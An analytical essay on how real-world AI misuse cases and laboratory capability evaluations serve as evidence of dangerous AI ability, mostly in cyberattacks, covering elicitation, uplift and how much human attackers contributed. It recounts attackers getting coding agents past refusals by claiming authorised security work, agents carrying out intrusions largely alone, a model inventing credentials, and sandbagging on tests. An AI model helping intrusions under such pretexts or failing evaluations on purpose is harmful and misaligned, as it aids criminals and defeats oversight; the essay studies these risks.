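# Real-world misuse and laboratory evaluations as evidence of dangerous AI capability

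## Two ways of learning what an AI system can do

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence need to know whether an AI model could, for example, break into a company's computers or help someone make a biological weapon. Part of their evidence comes from misuse, the deliberate harmful use of an AI system by a person or group outside any test. Criminals and states already use AI this way, and security firms, AI companies and journalists write up the cases they find. The rest comes from capability evaluations, controlled tests of whether a model can do a dangerous task, which developers and government institutes often run before a model's release. Most of the evidence of both kinds is about cyberattacks. In biology there are many tests but very few known cases of misuse.

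Two results from 2026 illustrate this evidence. The first comes from Unit 42, the team that investigates break-ins for the security company Palo Alto Networks. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware case, a break-in that ended with a demand for money. The attacker got in through a publicly reachable part of a company's software, and AI agents (models that act, look at the result and choose the next step) did most of what followed. They mapped the internal network, searched the company's code for passwords and used what they found to seize administrator control. All this took less than ten hours, while Unit 42 would expect human teams to need about two weeks. A person set the objectives and made the important decisions.

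The test result comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that builds simulated company networks and scores how well models attack them. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the hardest of these networks in every run they completed, with no human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. It also reports that no security team was watching and that a set-up error gave the model a head start.

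The five hours a model took alone and the ten hours a criminal took with AI agents cannot be compared directly, because the networks were different and the Institute and Unit 42 were answering different questions. The Institute tested what two models can do when nobody directs them or tries to stop them. Its result does not show whether any criminal could do the same with the public version of the model, which has its safeguards on. Unit 42 reported what one attacker achieved with AI at one company, and its account does not show how the agents would have done if the attacker had given them only a first instruction.

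### Ability, willingness and uplift

A model's capability is what it can do when someone prompts it well, equips it properly and gives it enough time, whether or not it usually does it. Its autonomous capability is the part of this that it can do without human help once someone has set the goal. The simulated network is direct evidence of autonomous capability. The ransomware case is evidence of what a person and some agents can do together, which may be much more than the agents could do alone, or hardly more.

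Much of the difficulty lies in prompting and equipping the model. Developers train models rather than design them by hand, so even they do not know everything a new model can do. Testers have to draw out its abilities, which is called elicitation. They rewrite prompts, let the model retry after a failure, train it further on the task, or improve its scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to chain steps together. Sometimes a small change to the prompt helps. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, mention a finding that a model did better when its prompt began with "Take a deep breath".

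When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have missed the technique that would have brought it out. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. Testers can partly address it by training the model on the dangerous task itself, since a model that still fails after such training is unlikely to succeed without it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert review that governments commissioned, notes that outside groups have reportedly used scaffolds to get more hacking ability out of some models than tests before release had shown.

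A model may also refuse to do something it is able to do. Developers add safeguards (refusals, filters and account monitoring) to prevent misuse. These change what a user gets out of the model but do not remove its underlying ability. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that researchers at OALABS recovered more than 1,000 sessions in which a man with little skill of his own used Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents to attack his victims, often with instructions as brief as "recon this". The agents objected ten times. He got past most of the objections by claiming to be doing authorised security work, which a real security professional would also say. The same model can therefore refuse a task under one description and carry it out under another, so a tester who stopped at the refusal would wrongly conclude that the model could not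 do the task.

Willingness can also refer to the model's own conduct rather than its developer's filters. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, separates dangerous capability from misalignment, the failure of a model to behave as its developers and users intend. A disobedient model may be too weak to hurt anybody, while an obedient one can be dangerous in the hands of a criminal. To do serious damage on its own account, an AI system would need both the ability and some tendency to act against people's wishes, and a criminal's success with an obedient model is evidence only about the ability.

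Even a real, freely available ability may add little danger if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with AI than with the other means available. Marginal risk is the harm an AI system makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow. Goldstein and Sastry credit the marginal risk argument to Kapoor and colleagues (2024) and illustrate it with a well-known exercise from 2023, in which MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four pathogens that might cause a pandemic, along with instructions for making them. The exercise drew policymakers' attention, but it had no comparison group using an ordinary search engine, so nobody could tell what the chatbot had added. Later studies that made this comparison had less clear-cut results.

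The evidence remains mixed. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a trial in which 153 people did laboratory work, and AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a multi-stage task. Both results can be right, because writing a protocol is a different task from carrying it out, and the trial used models from mid-2025.

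Marginal risk also depends on who is asking for help. CSIS compares an actor's needs to the rungs of a ladder. Every actor already has some, such as money, expertise, materials or access, and AI supplies some of the missing ones. The same model may therefore matter enormously to a novice and barely at all to an intelligence service. The reverse may be true if only a state can provide the remaining rungs. The cyber cases fit this picture. The ransomware attacker mostly gained speed, since Unit 42 saw no need for a previously unknown software flaw or unusually refined technique, while the man in the OALABS logs got the skill itself from the agents.

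### Plausibility, performance, observed use

Josh Goldstein, of Georgetown University, and Girish Sastry, then at OpenAI, proposed a common framework for all this evidence. It starts with a particular AI system and a particular malicious use, and examines the pair in three stages. Somebody must first think of the malicious use, so the framework misses dangers that nobody has imagined, which is a real limitation.

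The plausibility stage tests whether a system can produce a harmful result at all, even once. The usual method is red-teaming, in which experts act as hostile users and try to get that result. AI models can also do some of the probing. Success on a similar task may be enough. For example, a system that can design new harmless chemicals could plausibly design harmful ones. Evaluators must judge how close is close enough, and Goldstein and Sastry suggest a safety margin, so that a model that just falls short today still counts if further training could make it succeed. The great advantage of this stage is that it can take place before release, when there is still time to act on the results.

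Doing something once is a long way from doing it usefully. At the performance stage researchers measure how well, how reliably, how cheaply and how easily the system does the task, and whether it beats the alternatives. They have three main methods:

- Static benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a known standard. They are cheap and repeatable, but a model may have met the answers in its training data.
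- Experiments put AI or its output in front of people. In one that Goldstein and Sastry describe, Kreps and Kriner (2023) sent letters, some by people and some by AI, to 7,132 American state legislators, who answered the AI's letters only a few percent less often.
- Models of marginal utility estimate what an attacker would gain, for instance how much money a propagandist would save by using a language model when some of its output is unusable.

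Researchers cannot ethically give a new system to a real propaganda group and observe how the group uses it. They have to study stand-ins, whose goals may differ from those of real attackers.

In the last stage, observed use, investigators look at whether people actually misuse AI systems, what form the misuse takes, who is behind it and how often it happens. AI companies can monitor their own users, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it out of the developer's sight. For those models, journalists and investigators have to piece cases together from public traces. Incident databases then make it possible to compare cases. Unlike the earlier stages, observed use doesn't require guessing what attackers would want, and such guesses have a poor record. In the 1980s, as Goldstein and Sastry recall, American analysts feared that public encryption code would help the Soviets break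 into US networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide.

The simulated network provides evidence for the first two stages. A single success establishes plausibility, and success in every completed run, at around $50 for the quickest, is a measure of performance. The ransomware case is observed use. Goldstein and Sastry caution that investigators in any misuse case are looking at "behavior that is designed to be secret". Many cases go undetected, and if those differ systematically from the ones that become public, the public record is biased. Gathering more public cases does not correct this bias and can make it worse.

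The cases of 2026 fit the caveat. OALABS got its logs because the attacker had put his agents on someone else's server, and the owner noticed. During negotiations, the attacker told Unit 42 that advanced AI had been used, though Unit 42 also found technical signs of it. A third case surfaced when Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, scanned the web for copies of Cairn, an AI problem-solving platform popular with hackers, that users had accidentally left exposed. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that he found about two dozen in malicious use. These attackers were all careless or talkative, and we don't know how more careful ones use the same models.

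### Early warnings or ordinary crime

Goldstein and Sastry also acknowledge that they mainly discuss people using AI systems and say little about systems that act by themselves. That was a sensible choice in 2024, but much of the argument since then has been about such systems, because many people worry less about criminals than about an AI system that pursues a harmful goal with no person behind it. Apart from some accidents at AI companies, they have no such attacks to study. They do have crimes committed by people using AI, but they disagree about what those crimes are evidence of.

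The most prolific hacker Fagerland watched gave AI agents fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions about tactics and set them on more than 1,200 websites. They broke into over 100, typically after about 23 hours of probing, at roughly $50 per success. Fagerland sees this as a warning, and as real-life evidence that commercially available agents can carry out complex intrusions from start to finish without human intervention. If he is right, the hacker contributed a goal, a few hints and a budget, which raises the question of what would happen if the goal came from somewhere else.

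On the other reading, this is ordinary crime with a new tool. Bengio and colleagues found that AI had so far mostly sped up or scaled existing kinds of attack, and that the rise in attacks might partly reflect better detection. As of February 2026 they knew of no fully autonomous attack in the real world; in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, people still stepped in at the critical decisions. Fagerland's evidence is newer and weakens that last point considerably. It weakens the rest of the argument less, because a person still picked websites to rob and paid the bill, and Reuters could not establish how much data the break-ins yielded.

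The disagreement is about what the human contributed and whether an AI system could supply it too. A crime report seldom settles this, because only the combined result of the person's and the agents' work is visible. Evaluators can test the AI system without the person, but they usually remove the defenders and safeguards as well. The strength of each kind of evidence depends on its realism, the effort behind it, the motives of the people involved and how far outsiders can verify it.

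## Why misuse looks like a lower bound to some and an upper bound to others

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal, or perhaps a small gang, broke into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes an attacker with limited technical skill who relied on at least two commercial AI services for almost everything, from scanning tools to attack plans. The commands in the AI's plans were accurate, but the attacker could not debug an attack that failed or improvise when a network differed from the plan, and abandoned well-protected victims for easier ones.

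People can draw opposite conclusions about the AI from a case like this. The AI might have done far more for a user who knew how to handle a failed attack. If so, the crime is a lower bound, and the AI's true capability is at least as high as the crime shows. But a person set the aim, ran the tools and decided when to move on, so the crime may instead overstate what the AI could do alone. In that case, it is an upper bound on the AI's unaided capability.

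### The user as the weak link

Those who see misuse as a lower bound point to the attackers' limitations. Many have little skill, most want money quickly, and those who use commercial services have to get past the safeguards. Few will spend weeks improving a scaffold to find the model's limits. So the model can do at least what they got out of it, and probably a good deal more. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully showing it. In those terms, an unskilled user lowers the model's performance without changing its competence.

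Some of the best evidence that misuse can understate a model's capability comes from a hacking contest. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied a 24-hour capture-the-flag event, in which players break deliberately flawed programs to find a hidden string of text. The organisers wrote all 17 challenges for the event, so the answers were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Players had an AI assistant that ran on Anthropic's Claude models, and the researchers also ran autonomous agents on the same challenges with the same models. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100. The players' most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". Tang and colleagues concluded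 that the people were often the bottleneck.

Some of the gap between the agents and the players comes from the software. The best agents could install tools and run commands directly, while players typically ran the assistant's commands themselves and pasted back the results. Software also mattered among the agents. With the same model, the best agent solved 12 challenges and the worst solved three. An attacker with poor software may therefore see only a fraction of what the model can do.

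Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found much the same in biology. They gave novices several leading models and plenty of time, but the models alone often did better than the novices using them. On a molecular biology test with a maximum score of 1, novices with AI averaged 0.253, while the best model alone scored 0.492. On LAB-Bench, a set of research questions, novices with AI scored 0.422 and the best model alone scored 0.605. The novices scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, with 0.278 against 0.211. But a few participants had found questions from that test online, so I would not rely on that result.

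The evidence that safeguards hold attackers back is weaker. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that RAND, an American research organisation, ran for Britain's AI Security Institute. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at some point, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. In the biology study, 89.6% of the novices with AI gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. A refusal probably delays a determined criminal, but the delay may be very short.

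### What people add

The argument for an upper bound starts with the work people did for the AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work in the 2025 espionage campaign, with perhaps four to six critical human decisions per hacking campaign. But people had first chosen the targets, built the software that directed the model and tricked it into taking part. The model also sometimes made up login details or presented public information as a secret it had stolen. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, doubted the 90% figure and called the operation "a hybrid model" in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. She pointed out that people supervised the critical decisions and had to correct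 the model's errors.

Even if Anthropic's percentage is right, it is a poor guide to what the AI could have done alone. An attack usually succeeds only if every essential step does. The 10–20% of the work done by people may include the steps at which the AI would have failed, and a person may need only a minute to get it past them.

In the hacking contest, after the best agent had finished, Tang and colleagues asked its developers to retry the five challenges it had failed, this time with a person watching and stepping in. In one of them, the agent had to get a password out of a program that opened a window on the screen. The program would not start in the agent's text-only environment, and the agent used up its whole budget trying to run it. A person told it to stop and study the code instead, gave it a file that a firewall had blocked, and later prompted it to look at more of the program.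 The agent did the rest. With this sort of help, it solved two more challenges and reached 5,700 points, enough for first place. The person did a tiny share of the work, but the agent made no progress on that challenge without it.

A newer case leaves less room for this argument. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google's threat intelligence group traced the attack to an AI system named exploit_agent. Google's researchers say such tools trade stealth for speed, leaving noisy traces even as they succeed on their own. If nobody intervened during the attack, people contributed only what came before it, such as the goal and the system itself. Those contributions still count, but they are very different from correcting the AI's mistakes as it works.

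### Ten steps

Much of the disagreement goes away once we separate the steps the AI performed from the outcome of the whole operation. Suppose an attack has ten steps, all of which must succeed. The AI does eight, with a 95% chance of success at each, and a human does the other two without fail. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%.

Now take the human away. The table gives the result for an AI working alone under three different assumptions.

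| Who carries out the attack | Chance at each of the eight steps | Chance at each of the other two | Chance that the whole attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and human together | 95% | 100% | 66% |
| AI alone, used equally well | 95% | 50% | 17% |
| AI alone, with three tries at each of the other two steps | 95% | 87.5% | 51% |
| AI alone, better elicited | 99% | 90% | 75% |

Without better elicitation, the 66% success rate observed for the human and AI together is an upper bound on what the AI can do alone, which is 17%. With better elicitation, the AI alone reaches 75% and beats the pair. To do this, it has to improve at the two steps the human handled. An AI that was perfect at its own eight steps but still succeeded half the time at each of the other two would complete the task only a quarter of the time. If it succeeds 99% of the time at each of its eight steps, it overtakes the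 pair once it succeeds about 85% of the time at each of the other two.

The lower-bound argument is right about the eight steps, since the AI did them, but we have learned nothing about the two it never tried. The upper-bound argument is right about the outcome if the AI is used equally well with and without the human. I would add that the human must also be at least as good as the AI at the steps they take over. The example assumes a human who never fails, but many humans in the hacking contest failed.

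Even the claim about the eight steps needs some care. If an AI copies a database using a password that a person gave it, this shows that it can copy a database once it has the password, but not that it could have got the password itself. A single success also doesn't establish a 95% success rate, because investigators seldom know how many attempts failed first.

Treating the steps as independent is also a simplification. A made-up password at one step can ruin later steps, making a long attack harder than the multiplication suggests, although an agent that notices its mistake can retry, which makes the attack easier. Three independent tries at a 50% step give an 87.5% chance of at least one success, and that alone raises the AI from 17% to 51%. Against a real company, though, each failed try also gives somebody a chance to notice the attack.

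Doing this calculation for a real attack requires knowing whether a person or the model did each step. CSIS wants evaluators to record the human interventions that remain when a model performs a dangerous task, and the same record would be just as useful in a crime report.

### Novices and experts

Without such a list, the user's skill is the best clue to how much the AI contributed to a result. The table shows what one can learn from a success or a failure.

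| User | The attack succeeds | The attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | The most telling result. The user had little skill to add, so most of it came from the AI or from other ready-made tools. The man who breached 14 companies with coding agents is an example. | Weak evidence of a limit. The user may have missed what the AI could do, as AWS's attacker may have against well-protected networks. |
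| Expert | Ambiguous. The AI can do the steps it performed, but the expert may have done the hard ones, as in the campaign that Anthropic reported. | The best evidence of a limit, if the expert tried hard and in several ways. The challenges that Tang and colleagues' best agent could not solve even with human help are a modest example. |

Fadilpašić (2026) observes in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* that the man using the coding agents remained a newbie and left gaping holes in his work. His success is therefore better evidence of the agents' abilities, since it is hard to credit him with the difficult parts.

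A novice's success can still mislead if the target was easy. AWS saw no sign that its attacker had exploited any flaw in the firewalls. They got in through management pages that were open to the internet and had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication. Unskilled hackers were also getting results long before AI, and Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* describes how they relied on tools that other people had written. A novice's success is therefore strongest as evidence of an AI's capability when no ready-made tool could have done the same job.

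Novices' failures are even easier to misread. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the laboratory trial in which AI did not significantly help novices finish a multi-stage task. Participants had only four hours of training beforehand, and their use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The researchers think the trial may underestimate what more proficient novices could achieve, and that written benchmarks may overestimate how much a model helps untrained ones. Few people in either group finished the task, so the trial provides only weak evidence either way.

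In RAND's cyber trial, too, nearly all of the 157 participants failed the harder attack chains, with or without AI. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, and a person only had to deal with processes that hung. The trial used chatbots from 2025 and the retest used newer models in an agent, so we can't tell how much the older models could have done if they had been used better. Still, anyone who took the participants' failures as an upper bound on AI capability would have been wrong within months.

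An expert's failure after great effort is much harder to explain away, because the expert probably didn't use the model poorly. In the contest, the agent's developers could steer it as they liked and still left three of the 17 challenges unsolved. This is only modest evidence of a limit, since Tang and colleagues do not say how long the developers tried, and the models are now old. Crime provides even less evidence of this kind. Skilled attackers have no reason to publish their failures, and a failed attack often leaves nothing for investigators to find, so evidence of what AI can't do has to come mostly from tests.

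### When a model fails a test

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, argue that tests can prove that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one (*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, 2024). They base this on what Goldstein and Sastry call the capability elicitation problem. When a model fails a test, nobody has a principled way to tell whether the testers have already got the best out of it. The model might also pick up a missing skill from information it encounters while it works.

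Their main example is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities. In the original test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one common type of flaw. Google's Project Naptime then built a new scaffold, and the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. Treating the original 5% as an upper bound would have underestimated the model's ability by a factor of 20.

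So far this repeats the lower-bound argument, with the evaluator in place of the clumsy criminal. But Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for misuse. If evaluators are better than attackers at getting dangerous abilities out of a model, and they still fail, attackers will presumably fail too. The model may have hidden abilities, but those don't matter for misuse if no attacker can bring them out.

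This condition is hard to meet because evaluators would have to think of every route an attacker might take and be better than the attacker at all of them. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a state's intelligence services, whose abilities are secret. Evaluators can gain an advantage by using a version of the model without safety training, or by training it on the dangerous task. They lose that advantage if somebody steals the model, and they don't really have it with an open-weight model.

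Laboratory evaluations cannot reliably set an upper bound on what an AI system could do when acting on its own. The system might find uses for its abilities that no evaluator had thought of, or fail a test on purpose (sandbagging). Training the model on the task can counter sandbagging where people have good examples, such as known software flaws, but there are none for kinds of attack that humans have not yet discovered.

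I think Barnett and Thiergart are right that a failed test never proves a model lacks a capability. But it can be strong evidence if a capable model would almost certainly have passed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that tests can understate real-world risk when a model gets stuck on a problem a human could easily solve. The agent whose program would not start would have scored zero on that challenge, though a criminal with a little experience could have helped it past the problem.

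### How much do tests miss?

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) modelled the lower bound mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They put danger on a single scale, where an AI system has a true level, *T*, that nobody can see directly. Evaluators test for many levels, and their estimate, *E*, is the highest level at which a test detects danger. In the model, tests for levels above *T* never detect danger, so *E* can be lower than *T* but never higher.

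How far short it falls depends on the sensitivity of the tests, *r*, which can differ from one level to another. For the estimate to come out at some level *x* or lower, the tests must have missed everything between *x* and *T*. The probability of this is

P(*E* ≤ *x*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *x* to *T*.

If the sensitivity is a constant *k*, the chance that the tests miss all the danger above *x* is exp(−*k*(*T* − *x*)). This chance falls as the danger above *x* grows, because the tests have more chances to catch some of it. Suppose *k* is 0.5 and a system is five units past the level at which a government would want to act. The chance that every test has missed this is exp(−2.5), or about 8%. On average the estimate is about 1/*k* below the truth, or two units here. Tests four times as sensitive would cut that to half a unit.

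Bova and colleagues used the model to show what happens when testing is uneven. They set the danger threshold at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 and compared two hypothetical sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. With constant sensitivity, the weaker set had just under a 10% chance of never detecting that the threshold had been crossed. When the sensitivity of both sets collapsed above level 6, as it might if nobody had funded harder tests, that chance rose to 40%, while the stronger set still missed the crossing only about 10% of the time. When they moved the threshold into the poorly tested range, both sets missed the crossing more than 80% of the time.

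When tests find no dangerous capability, the result is good evidence that a system is below the threshold only if the tests are sensitive. Barnett and Thiergart's objection then becomes that nobody knows how sensitive the tests are. Bova and colleagues largely concede this, saying that the sensitivity of real evaluations is hard to work out and that their own assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice.

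One could similarly treat criminal cases as a very uneven set of tests. Their sensitivity would depend on how many attackers tried, how well they used the AI and how often investigators caught them. But one would have to drop the assumption that the estimate is never too high, because a skilled human can take an operation further than the AI could alone.

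## How much of the work the human attackers did

In the best-known estimate, Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the work in an espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025, which leaves 10–20% for the human attackers. These figures depend heavily on what counts as work. Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code in mid-September and spent ten days tracing it to a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them.

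### The espionage campaign

Anthropic counted what it calls tactical work, such as scanning networks, writing code to exploit a flaw, trying out passwords and sorting stolen data. It based the estimate partly on the pace of the requests, which at the peak often came several times a second, faster than any human hacker could work. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands" per second and corrected this the next day.) In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude took two to six hours to empty a database and the operator took five to twenty minutes. By these figures, the operator's share of the time was about 1% to 14%.

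The operators spent those minutes approving the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to get deeper into a network, and the final choice of what to take. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says that Claude attacked a target only after a person had reviewed what its scan found. Klein also says that the group mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off. He offered this as one sign of a link to the Chinese state, but it also suggests that the agents seldom ran unsupervised for long.

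The estimate seems to leave out the software that directed Claude, which people had to build before the campaign. Klein called this the hardest part of the system. The software divided each attack into small tasks, tracked progress and connected Claude to ordinary open-source hacking tools. An operator could then type in a target and click a button.

Counting this preparation can greatly increase the human share of the work. As a hypothetical example, suppose that people need 500 hours to build the software, and that each target then takes the AI 100 hours and a person one hour. People do 83% of the work (501 of 601 hours) if the group attacks one target, but 15% if it attacks 30. If the preparation is not counted, their share is 1% in both cases.

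Preparation has also become easier. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, reports that anyone can now download frameworks, such as PentAGI, that do much of what GTG-1002's software did. In one case, a single French-speaking hacktivist used AI agents against European political parties, media and related organisations, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Across the cases, people still mostly chose the targets, reviewed the results and worked out how to make money from them. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so they do not represent typical misuse. It also found that a person had directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. Giving the AI more of the work made attacks cheaper and faster, but attacks that used less AI could still do more damage.

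Outside researchers doubted the 2025 estimate from the start. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group asked why models would do what attackers wanted 90% of the time when everyone else had to put up with flattery, refusals and hallucinations. This objection is much weaker now, because within a year people with far less skill than GTG-1002, including the man who breached 14 companies, were getting the same kind of agent to hack for long stretches. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the techniques were all off the shelf. He was right, and Anthropic itself describes the group's tools as overwhelmingly open source, but the agent still did the work if it ran those tools by itself.

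Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but had a more serious complaint. CyberScoop quotes her as saying that nobody outside knew which tasks the AI had really accelerated, how often people had to intervene or how reliable the output was. Beaumont had also complained that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces defenders use to recognise an attacker. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared these privately with technology firms and research labs. But they would not normally show how the group divided the work between people and AI, so sharing them does not answer Easterly's questions.

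The group may also have been unusual. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could have run one privately. She suspected they wanted to be seen. If so, they may have given the AI more of the work than attackers who cared only about results would have.

### One attacker, two methods

Ars Technica also asked whether the group would have broken into more of its 30 targets with older methods that relied more on people. Nobody can rerun the campaign to find out, but Unit 42 later investigated a Chinese-speaking hacker who used both AI and such methods. The hacker ran the Chinese model DeepSeek through Hermes Agent, an open-source framework, and gave it orders over Telegram. For a session in May 2026, Unit 42 recovered the initial task but no further instructions.

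The agent first looked for systems running a product with a known flaw. It found 84 and identified one as vulnerable, but failed to exploit it and decided the product was not worth more effort. It then compared ten product families and settled on a workflow tool with about 25,000 installations in China. It sampled about 100 of these, checked the versions of roughly 40 and found three out of date. The exploit it had downloaded needed an upload form open to anyone, but the agent could not find one. Meanwhile, the hacker's manual attacks stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

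In this case the agent did all the work after the first instruction and compromised nothing, while the hacker's manual attacks succeeded. This isn't a fair comparison, because the two methods targeted different flaws in different products, and Unit 42 thinks the agent would have succeeded against targets with weaker settings. The hacker may also have used AI in the manual attacks. He had given Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, full access to the folders where the exploits were developed, but no record of the conversations survived.

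### What 832 banned accounts asked for

We can't tell from a few striking campaigns which tasks attackers usually give to AI. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They picked accounts with enough detail to classify, summarized what each had done, and matched the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, which gave them 13,873 observations.

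Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) used AI to write malware, but only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to another inside a network after breaking in. Some of the others may have done this by hand or with other software, and some probably never got that far. The data don't show how many did each, because Anthropic could see little of what attackers did without Claude.

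Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm the attacker asked for, and the observed or potential impact. Traditional formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. With addition, someone who builds working malware can still score highly even if nobody has found a victim. The score suits a company deciding which users to worry about, but Guru and colleagues point out that it does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

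GTG-1002 got the maximum score of 100, although many medium-risk accounts used at least as many techniques as its 30. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to how the group's software chained the techniques together. This supports Klein's earlier view that building the software was the important human contribution, though he co-wrote the study and it comes from the same company.

The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection of dangerous users may explain part of the rise. There are also signs that attackers' behavior changed. Searches for accounts inside victims' networks became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while the development of attack tools fell by 12%. These shifts are modest, so they are better evidence of the direction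 of the change than of its size. Anthropic also designed the score and chose where medium risk begins, and a different threshold could have produced a larger or smaller rise.

The most surprising finding is that attackers' technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (*r* = 0.28). Guru and colleagues took skill out of the score before making the comparison, since the score would otherwise partly correlate with itself. Differences in skill account for roughly 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (*r*² ≈ 0.08). The number of techniques an attacker used had a similar correlation, 0.27.

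The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. But Guru and colleagues describe lateral movement as one of the activities they weighted most heavily, so the scoring method may explain some of the difference.

### What the logs of their prompts contain

Talos, Cisco's threat research group, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in August 2026. Coding agents record their users' instructions on the computers where they run, and Talos collected many of these logs from attackers. It concluded that an attacker's skill largely determines how effectively they can use AI and how much they achieve with it.

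One of its novices wanted a tool for denial-of-service attacks, which knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. This person seemed to know little about programming and left all the development to the AI, with instructions such as "remove the auth part". When bots failed to connect or the program was too large for the server, the novice could only complain to the AI. The novice did get a basic working tool, and apparently already controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could send the traffic. But the AI increasingly refused to help as the tool's purpose became obvious, so the novice's difficulties came partly from the safeguards. A skilled programmer could still have fixed the tool without the AI's help.

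At the other extreme, the operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus divided the work of an attack among more than a dozen specialised agents and gave them 15 playbooks, each for a different stage. The toolkit could carry out an attack without human intervention, from the first scouting to lasting access to the victim's systems. Its operators ran campaigns over several months and broke into a series of organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia.

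The experts here did less during the attack than the novice, who was constantly at the keyboard. They had put their skill into the design beforehand, and the agents then reused it repeatedly without them. A small human share of the work can therefore mean either that the AI needed little help or that a skilled person had already provided that help.

Many attackers were good at one thing and poor at another. One, who ran a bulk-mail operation, understood email well but not software, and told the AI "u do it". His messages failed a standard check that email providers use to verify senders for the entire recorded period, but he noticed when the AI's statistics were implausible and made it investigate its mistakes. In another case, an AI assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions over two sessions while its Chinese-speaking user supplied goals, login details and an occasional hint. The assistant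 found a way to watch recordings from surveillance-camera sites without an account, but failed to take over a server.

Logs like these come closer than Anthropic's percentages to showing who did each step, but they can also mislead. Talos found signs of AI use throughout the servers of a Turkish-speaking hacker whose cryptocurrency-mining operation peaked at 582 connected miners. None of the recovered conversations directly linked the AI to building or running the mining tools. Someone who knew only that the hacker used AI heavily might have wrongly concluded that it played a large part in the mining.

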